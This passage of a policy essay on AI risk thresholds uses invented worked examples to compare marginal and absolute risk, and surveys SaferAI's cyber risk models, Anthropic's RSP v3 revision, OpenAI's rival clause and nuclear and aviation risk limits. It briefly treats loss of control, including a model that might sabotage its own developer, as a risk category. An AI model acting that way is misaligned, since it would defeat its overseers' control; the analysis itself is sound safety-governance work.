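| 0.001 | *u* = 1.1 (success rate 0.55%) | *u* = 2 (success rate 1%) |
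| 0.0001 | *u* = 1.01 (success rate 0.505%) | *u* = 1.1 (success rate 0.55%) |

The success rates in the table are only for attackers who get the model's help. The attackers, the model and the safeguards are the same in both rows, so the thresholds differ only because someone chose to accept less risk in one of them.

A change in the facts can have the same effect. If intelligence agencies discovered that groups make 20 attempts a year instead of two, the background rate would be 0.1, and the original limit would also put the threshold without safeguards at *u* = 1.01. Someone who sees only the published threshold cannot tell whether it is strict because the company believes there are many attackers or because it accepts very little risk.

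The formula also assumes that the number of attempts stays fixed. Suppose the model's release encourages one more attempt a year, but the model gives no real help. The rate of successes would still rise from 0.01 to 0.015. No test of the model's skill would detect this increase of 0.005, which is five times the original limit.

No one could check directly whether a model had reached *u* = 1.1, either. Researchers would have to observe more than 300,000 attempts with the model and as many without it to distinguish a success rate of 0.55% from one of 0.5% by the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference). Even for *u* = 2, they would need nearly 5,000 of each. In practice, evaluators measure something easier, such as how well novices do at one stage of the work, and then someone has to judge what the result means for the whole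 chain.

### The case for risk thresholds, and why they should not decide alone

For Koessler and colleagues, the main advantage of a risk threshold is that it concerns harm to society, so it can align companies' actions with the public's concerns. A company that relies on capabilities alone may put its effort into guarding against a skill that turns out to be harmless.

Risk thresholds also make different dangers comparable. If a company states its limits for cyber attacks and biological weapons in the same unit, such as expected deaths, it can see whether it is treating them consistently. If it skips this step, its capability thresholds may allow far more risk in one area than in another, and nobody would notice. Koessler and colleagues concede that risk estimates could allow the same comparison without any limit attached.

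A company that has just finished an expensive model has a strong incentive to conclude that the model's risk is acceptable. A risk limit set in advance makes that harder and gives the company a reason to act on its risk estimates. Because the limit does not prescribe particular safeguards, companies can look for cheaper or better ones, and regulators do not lock in measures that soon become outdated.

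Nobody can yet estimate these risks well. There are few past incidents to learn from, the probability of rare disasters is hard to estimate in any field, and researchers do not understand well why AI systems fail. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their models can do and how customers use them, and governments, which know more about how many dangerous groups exist and what those groups can do.

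Some people object that general-purpose AI is like electricity, and that its developers can neither foresee all its consequences nor answer for them. Koessler and colleagues accept the concern but note that the law routinely deals with it, because causing a harm does not by itself make someone liable. A regulator could likewise specify which harms count. They think the case for limits is strongest where a single event could do great damage and no other firm, such as one that built a product on the model, can be held accountable.

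A harder problem is that a strict limit rewards low estimates. In the worked example, suppose an analyst who wants the model released estimates one attempt a year instead of two, and a 0.3% chance of success instead of 0.5%. Few people could prove either figure wrong. The background rate falls to 0.003, and the threshold without safeguards rises from *u* = 1.1 to about 1.33, so the company can release a model that gives attackers more than three times as much extra help.

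Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates, or require companies to use outside assessors and divide the work among them. One assessor might estimate only how much a model helps attackers acquire a pathogen, and another only how much it helps them release it, so that neither can steer the overall estimate towards a convenient answer. This would probably help prevent deliberate skewing, but it would do less about ignorance, since every assessor would still be guessing about attackers whom hardly anyone has observed.

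Finally, whoever sets a risk threshold has to make uncomfortable choices, such as how much to value a human life or the interests of future generations. Koessler and colleagues answer that companies already make these choices implicitly whenever they release a model.

Because the estimates are unreliable, Koessler and colleagues would not bind a company to its risk threshold. A company might keep a capability threshold that appears to allow too much risk, either because the capability brings large benefits or because there is good reason to distrust the estimate. It would also consider expert judgement and principles of safe design, such as having several independent layers of protection.

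This is sensible while the estimates are poor, but the limit then gives less protection against motivated reasoning, because a company that can set it aside for a good reason can look for reasons to do what it already wants. Koessler and colleagues also describe a middle course that seems better, in which crossing the limit triggers a procedure. The company might have to tell its board or a regulator, who could have the power to veto the decision, or run further in-depth tests, perhaps with outside evaluators.

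### Putting in real numbers

SaferAI, a French non-profit, has made two early attempts to put real numbers into this kind of calculation, both for cyber attacks. Criminals attack computers every day, so there is more data on cyber attacks than on biological weapons. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos et al., 2025) points out that the data are still scarce, that an attack on one system can spread to others, and that attackers adapt so quickly that models built on past data soon become obsolete.

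The earlier attempt, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), was a pilot on a single step of one attack. In the scenario, a criminal group tricks its way into a large American company with targeted emails, installs malware, and then steals data or money. Murray and colleagues wanted to know how likely the group was to succeed at the malware step, given its AI model's score on Cybench, a benchmark of 40 hacking puzzles.

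The researchers picked five puzzles of increasing difficulty. The fastest human team had solved the easiest in 7 minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. For each puzzle, experts at a two-hour online workshop estimated the group's chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest one its AI could solve. As a starting point, the researchers gave them professional forecasters' estimate of the chance without AI, which was 25%. The experts had a few minutes to make each estimate, then discussed it in their workshop groups and revised it.

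With the models of the time, such as OpenAI's o1, the experts put the chance at 30–35%. With a model that could solve the whole benchmark, they put it at 40–65%. If the other steps of the attack stay the same, this range means AI would make the whole attack 1.6 to 2.6 times as likely to succeed. If a company had set its threshold at *u* = 2, it could not have told from this exercise whether such a model had crossed it.

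The sample was also tiny. Of the 20 experts the team invited, seven answered every question, and the team discarded the answers of two participants who had misunderstood what they were asked. Murray and colleagues emphasise how much the experts disagreed, and take this as a reason to design benchmarks that more closely resemble the steps of a real attack.

In December 2025, SaferAI followed this with *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), which models nine complete attacks. The attackers range from an amateur who redirects invoices to a leading state's best cyber unit stealing missile designs. For each attack, the paper estimates the four factors in the product above, first without useful AI and then with it, and expresses the result as expected damage in dollars per year. It calculates the chance of success by splitting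 the attack into steps from a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics and multiplying the chances of completing each step.

One of the nine is about gangs of about ten people who break into firms with 75 to 250 employees, copy their data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom. Without AI, the team's best guesses were 10 such gangs, 200 attempts per gang per year, a 6.4% chance of success per attempt and about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these gives $102 million of damage a year.

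The estimated number of gangs shows how rough the inputs are. Murray and colleagues assumed that about 700 groups and individuals carry out attacks with rented ransomware, that about 200 of these are gangs of the right size, and that 40% of those gangs go after firms of this size. They then assumed that 40% of the remaining gangs both copy and encrypt data, and that 29% of those break in through a software flaw. This left about 10 gangs. Other plausible assumptions gave 1 or 40.

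They gave similar ranges for the other factors, with 75 to 500 attempts a year and roughly $0.35 million to $1.9 million in damage per success. If the chance of success stayed at 6.4%, the yearly damage would be under $2 million with all of these factors at the low end and about $2.4 billion with all of them at the high end. The errors are very unlikely to line up like that, so the team combined the factors more realistically by running simulations that drew each one at random from its range many thousands of times. But even a much narrower spread would be wide compared with the effects that a threshold is meant to catch.

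The team then linked each factor to AI performance on Cybench or on BountyBench, a set of 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 experts the team approached did this for the ransomware model. A full set is 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a rationale, and the experts went through two rounds with a discussion in between, a process that takes weeks or months. For the other eight attacks, the team had Claude Sonnet 4.5 simulate five different cybersecurity experts, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

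In seven of the nine models, the best AI of October 2025 raised the expected damage. In the other two, which cover state espionage and ransomware against large firms, the expected damage fell. The simulated experts thought that AI tools might get in the way of such skilled attackers. But part of the fall is an artifact of the method. The simulated experts gave narrower ranges than those in the estimates of damage without AI, and this cut off the very high values and lowered the average.

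The ransomware model is the only one that both humans and the simulated experts assessed. They roughly agreed on the chances of completing each step, with an average gap within 6%. For quantities such as the number of gangs, the simulated experts' figures were up to 70% lower. Because these gaps multiply, the two groups' estimates of how much AI increases the total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. In a real decision, a difference that large could make the choice of estimators matter as much as making the limit ten times stricter.

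The human estimates were also skewed, with a few very high values pulling the average above the middle half of the results. Whether a model exceeds a company's risk limit could therefore depend on whether the company uses the average or a typical estimate. Murray and colleagues note that some decision-makers may prefer to know the chance that harm will exceed a certain amount, which would at least make the extreme cases visible.

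They list many other weaknesses. Some steps had no suitable benchmark, so they linked ransom negotiations to puzzles that include cryptography, reasoning that a victim's willingness to pay may depend on how good the encryption is. They assumed that attackers could get around all safeguards and that defenders would not improve, which both push the estimates up. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage. The "current" AI in the study also dates from almost a year before OpenAI classified Astra as Critical.

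The exercise does offer a way to argue productively. Someone who thinks $102 million is far too low can say whether the mistake lies in the number of gangs, the number of attempts or the damage. A threshold that depends on the word "significantly" contains no comparable figures to correct.

### Safety margins

A company can allow for error in its risk estimate by adding a safety margin, which means setting its threshold lower than the calculation implies. Google DeepMind uses a version of this margin: its early-warning alerts go off below its Critical Capability Levels.

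In the worked example, safeguards that stop 90% of misuse put the threshold at *u* = 2. If tests may miss up to a quarter of a model's true effect, a measured value of 1.5 could mean a true value of 2, so the company should act at 1.5. If the safeguards might also stop only 80% of misuse, the true threshold could be 1.5, and the company should act at a measured value of about 1.13. Together, these two fairly modest uncertainties cancel most of the increase in the threshold that the safeguards allowed.

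Better tests and better evidence about safeguards would shrink this margin, but its size also depends on how sure a company wants to be of staying under its limit. Being 99% sure requires a bigger margin than being 90% sure. Koessler and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between two mistakes: accepting a risk that is too high and holding back a model that is safe enough. They think the margin should be larger when the harm is greater and harder to reverse, which would make it largest for biological weapons and loss of control.

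### Adding up different risks

The example dealt with one danger and one model. A company's framework covers several dangers, and the public is exposed to all of them from every company at once. There is no agreed method for adding up these risks.

If a company allows 0.001 added catastrophes a year from each of biology, cyber attacks, chemistry and loss of control, it is accepting up to 0.004 in total. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit should therefore be stricter the fewer scenarios it covers. They cite American rules for rocket launches, which used to set a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of explosive debris, toxic release and blast. The regulator later replaced these limits, which added up to 90 in a million, with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three dangers combined.

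A shared limit gives the operator more freedom, since a rocket that releases almost nothing toxic can carry more risk from debris. For an AI company, it would mean that strong protections against biological misuse could make up for weak ones against cyber attacks. Some people would find that efficient, but others would object that the victims of cyber attacks gain nothing from the stronger biological protections.

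The launch regulator could count the same kind of casualty each time, but AI risks come in different units, and combining deaths with economic losses requires putting a price on a life. Murray and colleagues avoided this by measuring everything in dollars, though they acknowledge that cyber attacks can also cause psychological and physical harm, including deaths. Averaging also gives a thousand accidents that kill one person each the same weight as one accident that kills a thousand, although many regulators are stricter about the large accident.

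The risks are also not independent. In one of the nine cyber risk models, criminals steal passwords and sell them to others, who may use them for ransomware. Much of the damage happens only after the sale, and a ransomware risk model may already include it, so adding the two totals could count the same losses twice. But an AI model that is good at both hacking and biology might allow an attack that neither of the separate risk models contains.

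Adding up the risks from different companies' models is also unreliable. If twenty models were each just under the limit of 0.001 extra successes a year, their risks would add up to about 0.02, twice the background rate in the example. The real figure could be lower, because an attacker who already has one good model may gain little from another, or higher, because the attacker can pick whichever model has the weakest safeguards.

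Murray and colleagues recognise that someone deciding whether to release an AI model would want to know its effect on total cyber risk. They cannot provide that figure because they had to define each scenario narrowly to be able to estimate its risk. Covering more of the field with the same accuracy would take many more risk models.

### How the companies' frameworks score

A SaferAI assessment in December 2025 examined, among other things, whether companies already do any of this in their published policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. For each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, it gave a percentage score, quotations from the framework, the reasoning behind the score and a suggestion for improvement.

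Their ideal framework resembles the scheme of Koessler and colleagues. The company states its risk tolerance, the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity. It then turns this into pairs of measurable triggers, each specifying how effective the safeguards must be once a model reaches a certain level of danger. The company has to use risk modelling to show why each pair keeps the residual risk within the tolerance, and it should include safety margins in the triggers.

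Anthropic had the highest overall score, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, had the lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

| Area | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Risk identification, including risk modelling | 16% | 47% |
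| Risk analysis and evaluation, including risk tolerance | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |

A company could improve its governance a lot by copying its rivals, but copying would help much less with analysing risk and deciding what is acceptable, where even the best practices combined score only 39%. Every company scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance. Their thresholds often relied on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

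The percentages have limitations. Stelling and colleagues assessed what companies had written down, which may differ from what they do, and looked for the presence of commitments more than their quality. They took their ideal from an earlier proposal by Siméon Campos and others. Campos also helped write the assessment, so SaferAI was partly judging companies by its own proposal. A company that thinks numerical risk estimates are still too unreliable to publish would score badly for a defensible choice. Some of the documents, including Anthropic's, have since changed.

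The low scores on risk tolerance are harder to dismiss, because anyone can check the frameworks for a stated limit. Stelling and colleagues conclude that companies without one may be unable to show that their thresholds and safeguards are set at the right level. A stated limit would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards.

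## Total risk, added risk and the choice of baseline

A limit on risk can apply to absolute risk, which is the total level, including risk that would exist anyway, or to marginal risk, which is what a model adds to a chosen baseline, such as the models people can already use. The same model can fail a test of absolute risk and pass a test of marginal risk, and its result on the marginal test can depend on the baseline.

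### How the same model passes and fails

In the earlier example about biological weapons, attackers without help from AI succeed 0.01 times a year. Suppose, again with invented figures, that companies A and B have each built a model that would raise this rate to 0.015 on its own. An attacker needs only one good model, so having both available raises the rate only slightly more, to 0.0152. B has already released its model, and A is deciding whether to release its own.

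| Baseline | Rate without A's model | Rate with A's model | Risk A's model adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world with neither model | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.005 |
| A world that already has B's model | 0.015 | 0.0152 | 0.0002 |

If the limit on added risk is 0.001, A's model adds five times the limit when measured against the first baseline, and far less than the limit when measured against the second. If the limit is instead a total risk of 0.012 a year, A's model fails because B's model has already pushed the total above 0.012.

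B can make the same calculation. Once A's model is released, B's adds only 0.0002 to the risk from A's alone. Each company can therefore truthfully report an added risk of 0.0002. These figures total 0.0004, but the two models together add 0.0052, so 0.0048 of the added risk appears in neither report.

### The baselines in use

Companies compare their models with older tools, their own previous models, rivals' models and human experts. A single policy may use several of these baselines.

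OpenAI compares its models with the tools of 2021. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic compared what novices could achieve with full access to a model to what they could achieve with the online resources of 2023, given funding and up to a year. It chose a fixed date to see how much risk the current generation of models was creating. Its present policy still uses the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for novel weapons. A fixed date keeps last year's models out of the baseline, but Anthropic admitted in 2025 that the comparison was hard to make. It is probably getting harder, since a control group would have to work without tools that many people now use every day.

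Anthropic has mainly used comparisons with its own earlier models to decide when a new assessment is needed. Under the 2025 policy, a model needed full testing if it was notably more capable than the last fully tested model, or if six months of improvements had built up. These comparisons affect which models get close attention, but they do not determine whether a risk is acceptable.

The 2025 policy also required Anthropic to show that attackers were highly unlikely to get consistent help that greatly increased their ability to cause a catastrophe "relative to other available tools". Anthropic therefore used a 2023 baseline to define the dangerous capability but a present-day baseline to judge its safeguards. Meta's test of whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe also uses a present-day baseline. Such a baseline rises whenever anyone releases a better model.

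Another baseline is the ability of human experts. Anthropic's upper weapons threshold in 2025 was the point at which a model could raise a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to roughly the level of a world-class state programme. Comparing models with experts is useful for describing ability but is a poor measure of risk, because a leading specialist can work for only a few programmes and may refuse, whereas copies of a model can help thousands of people at once.

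### Anthropic's change of February 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep the absolute risk from its own models at acceptable levels. If a model needed stronger protections than the company had, staff would look for a stopgap, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If no stopgap was good enough, Anthropic would withdraw the model, or delete its weights if the problem was security. It would also pause training any model at least as capable until the security was ready.

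A footnote qualified this with an exception, so the old policy already contained an argument from marginal risk. If another developer passed a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or was about to, and so posed a serious risk to the world, Anthropic might lower its own requirements because it would add little to the risk. It would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

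In version 3, Anthropic separated what it plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and stopped promising to follow the recommendations alone. It blamed a collective action problem. The overall risk depends on several developers, and if one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. (It also described the old promise as one made without regard to what other developers did, which overlooks the footnote.)

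The announcement gave more practical reasons. Anthropic had found that its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial had not settled the matter. The political climate had turned against regulation. The higher levels of protection might also be impossible for one company to reach alone. RAND, an American research institute, had described security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have formally kept its promise by defining the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would defeat their purpose.

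Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, defended it the same day in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the higher thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to protect the weights from state-backed thieves by then, short of pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something with a similar effect. He thought it would be a mistake for Anthropic to do this alone, and he expected others to see a pause as a false alarm while the evidence remained ambiguous. He also wrote that he does not think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem, which seems inconsistent with the policy's own explanation.

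Conditional promises are the usual remedy for a collective action problem, and version 3 has two that involve delay. Both apply to models past the threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will at least match their precautions, even if that requires delay. Neither promise covers a close race with at least one careless rival, which is the case that originally worried Anthropic. In April Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause in any circumstances. The current policy also states an intention, but does not promise, to "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer.

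In exchange, Anthropic committed to admitting when its models pose significant absolute risk, even if their marginal risk is small. If it thinks the risk from the industry is high and goes ahead partly because of what rivals are doing, it must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and explain how the comparison affected its decision. It must also set out the benefits of going ahead and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

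### The case that Anthropic gave up a binding commitment

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, called the new policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments" in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He agreed with TIME magazine that Anthropic had dropped its flagship safety pledge, and added that many people had relied on the old promises when making important decisions.

Mowshowitz argues that the old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they bound Anthropic to do what it had promised, even if that proved expensive, or at least to admit that it hadn't. Now, he says, Anthropic promises a strong argument and decides for itself whether the argument is strong, and a company can always convince itself if enough is at stake. He also complains that a finished model doesn't have to pass any fixed check before release. Since the policy no longer requires Anthropic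 to maintain the practical ability to pause, he worries that it may not even consider pausing.

Some of this goes too far, because the conditional promises to delay are commitments, even if Anthropic can rewrite them, and the Responsible Scaling Officer still approves relevant deployments. But a model has no fixed condition to meet when rivals are close behind, which is when the pressure to release it will be greatest.

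Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise its policy, though he accepts that the company is responsible for giving the impression that it couldn't. He fears that rigid promises can force a company into burdensome measures that do little for safety, and that staff will follow the letter of the rule instead of its purpose. But he also believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to certain jailbreaks without something very much like the old policy, which supports the critics. He answers that this pressure comes from the embarrassment of missing a public standard, and that the standard doesn't have to be an ironclad promise. It is too early to know whether missing a goal they have openly called non-binding will embarrass companies as much.

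GovAI, a research organisation, took a position between the two sides. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it prefers honesty about constraints to commitments that a company would not follow in practice, but it worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### OpenAI's clause on rivals

Under its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm rigorously that this has happened, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

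That last condition sets a minimum, which Anthropic's old footnote did not, but the careless rival determines how low the minimum is. Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 90% of misuse, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 20%. If all three had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to 30% and still be more protective than the fourth. Each could also argue that it was adding little risk, since attackers would use the fourth model anyway. If all three did drop to 30% and a government then made the fourth company withdraw its model, attackers could turn to any of the three, whose safeguards would now stop only 30% of misuse.

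### How small steps accumulate

Comparing each model with the one before it has a different weakness, which is that small increases in risk can compound. If a company allows each release to be up to 10% riskier than the last, and uses the whole allowance every time, the risk after *n* releases is 1.1ⁿ times the original.

| Release | Risk compared with the previous release | Risk compared with the starting point |
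|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.10 | 1.21 |
| 4 | 1.10 | 1.46 |
| 8 | 1.10 | 2.14 |

Every release passes, but after eight of them the risk has more than doubled. At one release every two months, Mowshowitz's rough figure for the current pace, that takes sixteen months. The risk would pass ten times its original level at the 25th release, after just over four years. If the company had measured the same 10% limit from the original level instead, the second release would have failed.

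The steps can come from different companies. If company A's new model is 10% riskier than company B's, and B's next one is 10% riskier than A's, eight such releases between them more than double the risk, just as eight from one company would. Each company can still point out that it stayed close to its rival.

Small steps are also hard to detect. Evaluators need far more attempts to detect a 10% rise in attackers' success rate than to detect a doubling. If eight successive models each raise the rate by 10%, it more than doubles, but a company that tests each model only against its predecessor could miss every rise. A single comparison with the starting point would have revealed the change.

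Anthropic's rules partly protect against risk building up over a series of small releases. A new release needs its own risk analysis if it is significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public, so several small increases in capability can together trigger a new analysis. Each Risk Report must also assess the absolute risk that remains after safeguards. These rules require Anthropic to analyse risk, but they don't limit how far it may rise.

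Total risk could instead fall. If each more capable model adds 10% to the risk and better safeguards and defences then cut the result by 10%, the total falls by 1% each time, since 1.1 × 0.9 = 0.99. Measuring against a fixed baseline would show this decline too.

### How much one company's restraint achieves

A company that holds back its model may reduce risk very little. In the example with two companies, if A keeps its model off the market, the rate of successful attacks is 0.015 instead of 0.0152, just over 1% lower. A also gives up revenue, and perhaps safety research that it could only do on a leading model. This is a good argument against holding back when the danger is misuse and attackers can already get the same help elsewhere.

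The argument from marginal risk is much weaker for a company in the lead. If no rival offers the capability, there is no existing risk to subtract, so the marginal risk is about as large as the risk the model would pose if it had no rivals. Anthropic's promise to delay when it is clearly ahead fits this reasoning. But Anthropic also warns that it will often lack the information to tell whether it is clearly ahead, since it would have to know what its competitors are about to finish.

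The argument is also weaker for loss of control. A model that might sabotage its own developer is a separate source of danger, and B's carelessness does not make A's model any less likely to do so. The two risks roughly add up, so if A holds back, it removes its whole share of the total.

Rivals may also respond to what a company does. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted policies broadly similar to Anthropic's first one within months, which Anthropic counts as a success of that policy. If a company can raise its rivals' standards by example, it can presumably lower them too, as GovAI fears. Some of the risk from rivals would then result from the company's own choices, so it could not fairly treat all of that risk as background.

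### The railway rule

European railways have a comparative rule that prevents risk from creeping upwards in this way. Under GAMAB, from the French *globalement au moins aussi bon* ("overall at least as good"), a new transport system must be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Because the rule applies to overall safety, designers can accept more of one risk if they reduce another enough. A new metro line could have slightly more accidents at the doors, for example, if a reduction in collisions made up for them.

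Under GAMAB, each new system may be no riskier than the one before it, so the permitted risk should not rise even after eight successive systems. It can fall if a new system turns out safer than the old one and becomes the standard for the next.

The rule would need changes to work for AI. A new train often replaces an old one, but a new AI model usually joins a growing number of others, so the total risk can rise even if each model is as safe as the last. A model with a new capability has no obvious equivalent to match. GAMAB also depends on the existing level of risk being acceptable. Railways have a long accident record, and passengers know roughly what risk they are accepting when they board. People who never use AI have not agreed to the risk from today's models in any comparable way, so matching that risk may not be good enough.

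### Which difference matters

Researchers can in principle estimate how large each difference is. To see how much a model adds, they can compare novices who use it with novices who have only a search engine, or with novices who use a rival's model. They can also study whether rivals would go ahead regardless, but their conclusions would be much less certain. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes into account the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Whether those risks are unavoidable is partly a factual question, which a company could get wrong.

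The answer also depends on who is deciding. Company A cannot withdraw B's model, so it must take the rate of 0.015 as given. A government with authority over both companies could allow both models or neither, which makes the relevant difference 0.0052. Anthropic thinks the best way to implement its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to govern all the leading developers.

The numbers also do not determine what a company is responsible for. One person might think it is responsible only for the difference its own decision makes, while another might think it should not sell something this dangerous, whatever its competitors do. Further tests of A's model would not narrow that disagreement.

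## How nuclear power, aviation and food safety set acceptable risk

Regulators of aircraft, reactors and food have faced similar disagreements for decades, and many have responded by publishing a limit. Some derived the limit from accident records, while others set it through public debate. Food regulators also tried to separate the scientific assessment from the decision about how much risk to accept.

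### One in a billion

Manufacturers of American airliners must design each aircraft's systems so that any catastrophic failure condition is "extremely improbable", meaning it has a chance of about one in a billion per flight-hour. A failure condition is a particular way for the systems to go wrong, and it is catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

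According to the Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the one-in-a-billion figure comes from the British regulators who certified Concorde in the 1960s. They estimated that a severe accident happened about once in every million hours of flight, and that hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems caused roughly a tenth of these accidents. They therefore wanted Concorde's systems to cause a severe accident less than once in 10 million hours. Adding up every hazard to check this was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, which came to one in a billion per hour of flight.

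The FAA adopted the approach in 1982. It has kept the number because it considers the safety of aircraft built this way acceptable.

Under this reasoning, new aircraft should be about as safe as flying already was. The reasoning also depends on two round-number guesses. If an aircraft had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total risk would be three times what the British regulators intended.

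Regulators allow less severe failures to happen more often. The limit is about one in 10 million per flight-hour for a failure that would kill or seriously injure a few people, and one in 100,000 for a failure that might cause lesser injuries. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), an amendment to the underlying regulation, standardised the criteria across aircraft systems.

A manufacturer cannot satisfy the FAA with a probability calculation alone. With very narrow exceptions, no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however unlikely. A design that meets the probability limit can also fall short if experience suggests that the failure does happen. For emergency evacuation equipment, the FAA requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability instead of applying the probability limits, because evacuations vary so much that it could not define suitable scenarios.

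### The American nuclear safety goals

American nuclear regulators had few accidents from which to estimate risk. The law required "adequate protection" of the public without defining it, and for two decades officials licensed reactors without quantifying the remaining risk. According to *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, a history published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2025, no method for estimating a reactor's overall risk existed until 1975. After a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in 1979, a presidential commission urged the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for.

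The Commission's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards drafted trial goals in 1980. The history calls choosing such limits a "predominantly social and political task", distinct from the technical task of estimating the risks. In 1981 the Commission held two workshops, where people from industry, public interest groups and universities discussed ethics and economics as well as engineering. It published a proposal for comment in 1982, revised it in 1983 and evaluated it for two years before adopting a final policy in August 1986.

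The policy sets two qualitative goals: a nuclear plant should add no significant risk to anyone's life or health, and its risk to society should be no worse than that of competing ways to generate electricity. It supports them with two numerical objectives. For an average person within a mile of the plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of death from all other accidents. For the population within 10 miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes. Americans then had roughly a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in an accident each year, so the first objective comes to about 1 in 2 million a year.

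The Commission thought 0.1% was low enough that people living nearby would have no special reason to worry. It did not claim that anything higher would be significant, and many in the industry had argued for 1%. The Commission also chose the 10-mile radius. Earlier versions of the cancer objective used 50 miles, which would have made it easier to meet because most of the people in the average would have lived too far away to receive much radiation.

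Engineers also needed limits tied more directly to the reactor itself. In 1987 the advisory committee proposed a hierarchy with the qualitative goals at the top and the health objectives below them. The third level limited large releases of radioactive material to one in a million per reactor-year. The lowest level limited the chance of a core melting to 1 in 10,000 a year and capped the chance of a melted core leading to a large release at 1 in 10.

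Koessler and colleagues' scheme for AI similarly works down from a limit on harm to a capability that evaluators can test. But in schemes like this, the limits at different levels may not be consistent with each other. A reactor exactly at both of the lowest limits would have a large release once in 100,000 years, ten times as often as the next limit up allows. The Commission found such subsidiary limits useful but saw no need to write them into the policy.

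### Britain's two limits and ALARP

Britain's limits originated in the public planning inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the inquiry, recommended in 1986 that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the industrial safety regulator, publish guidelines on tolerable risk so that the public, experts and Parliament could respond. HSE responded with *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), invited comments and published them all. A second inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, then examined the document closely, and HSE revised it in 1992.

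As Koessler and colleagues note, British nuclear regulators treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major accident hazards, explains that a risk between the two limits is tolerable only if it is as low as reasonably practicable.

Both limits are close to familiar risks. Traffic killed more than 5,000 people a year in Britain at the time, or roughly 1 person in 10,000, while the chance of dying in a gas fire or explosion at home was about 1 in a million.

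HSE distinguishes tolerating a risk from accepting it. People tolerate a risk when they live with it to get a benefit, trusting that someone is controlling it and will reduce it further if possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it much as it is. By these definitions, OpenAI's promise to stay within "acceptable risk levels" is stricter than what HSE asks of a nuclear plant, though OpenAI probably does not use "acceptable" in that sense.

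HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* later extended the scheme beyond the nuclear industry, after a consultation that drew over 150 responses. Nuclear inspectors use more detailed targets, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) says derive from arguments at public inquiries and from government policy statements. These targets are not legal limits. The legal duty is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable.

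Suppose an extra pump at a reactor would prevent 0.001 deaths a year for 40 years, or 0.04 deaths in total. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the pump is worth £80,000. An ordinary cost-benefit test would reject a pump that cost £200,000. Under ALARP the answer depends on when a cost becomes "grossly disproportionate". If that means more than three times the benefit, the operator must pay up to £240,000, and if it means more than ten times, up to £800,000. (All these figures are invented.)

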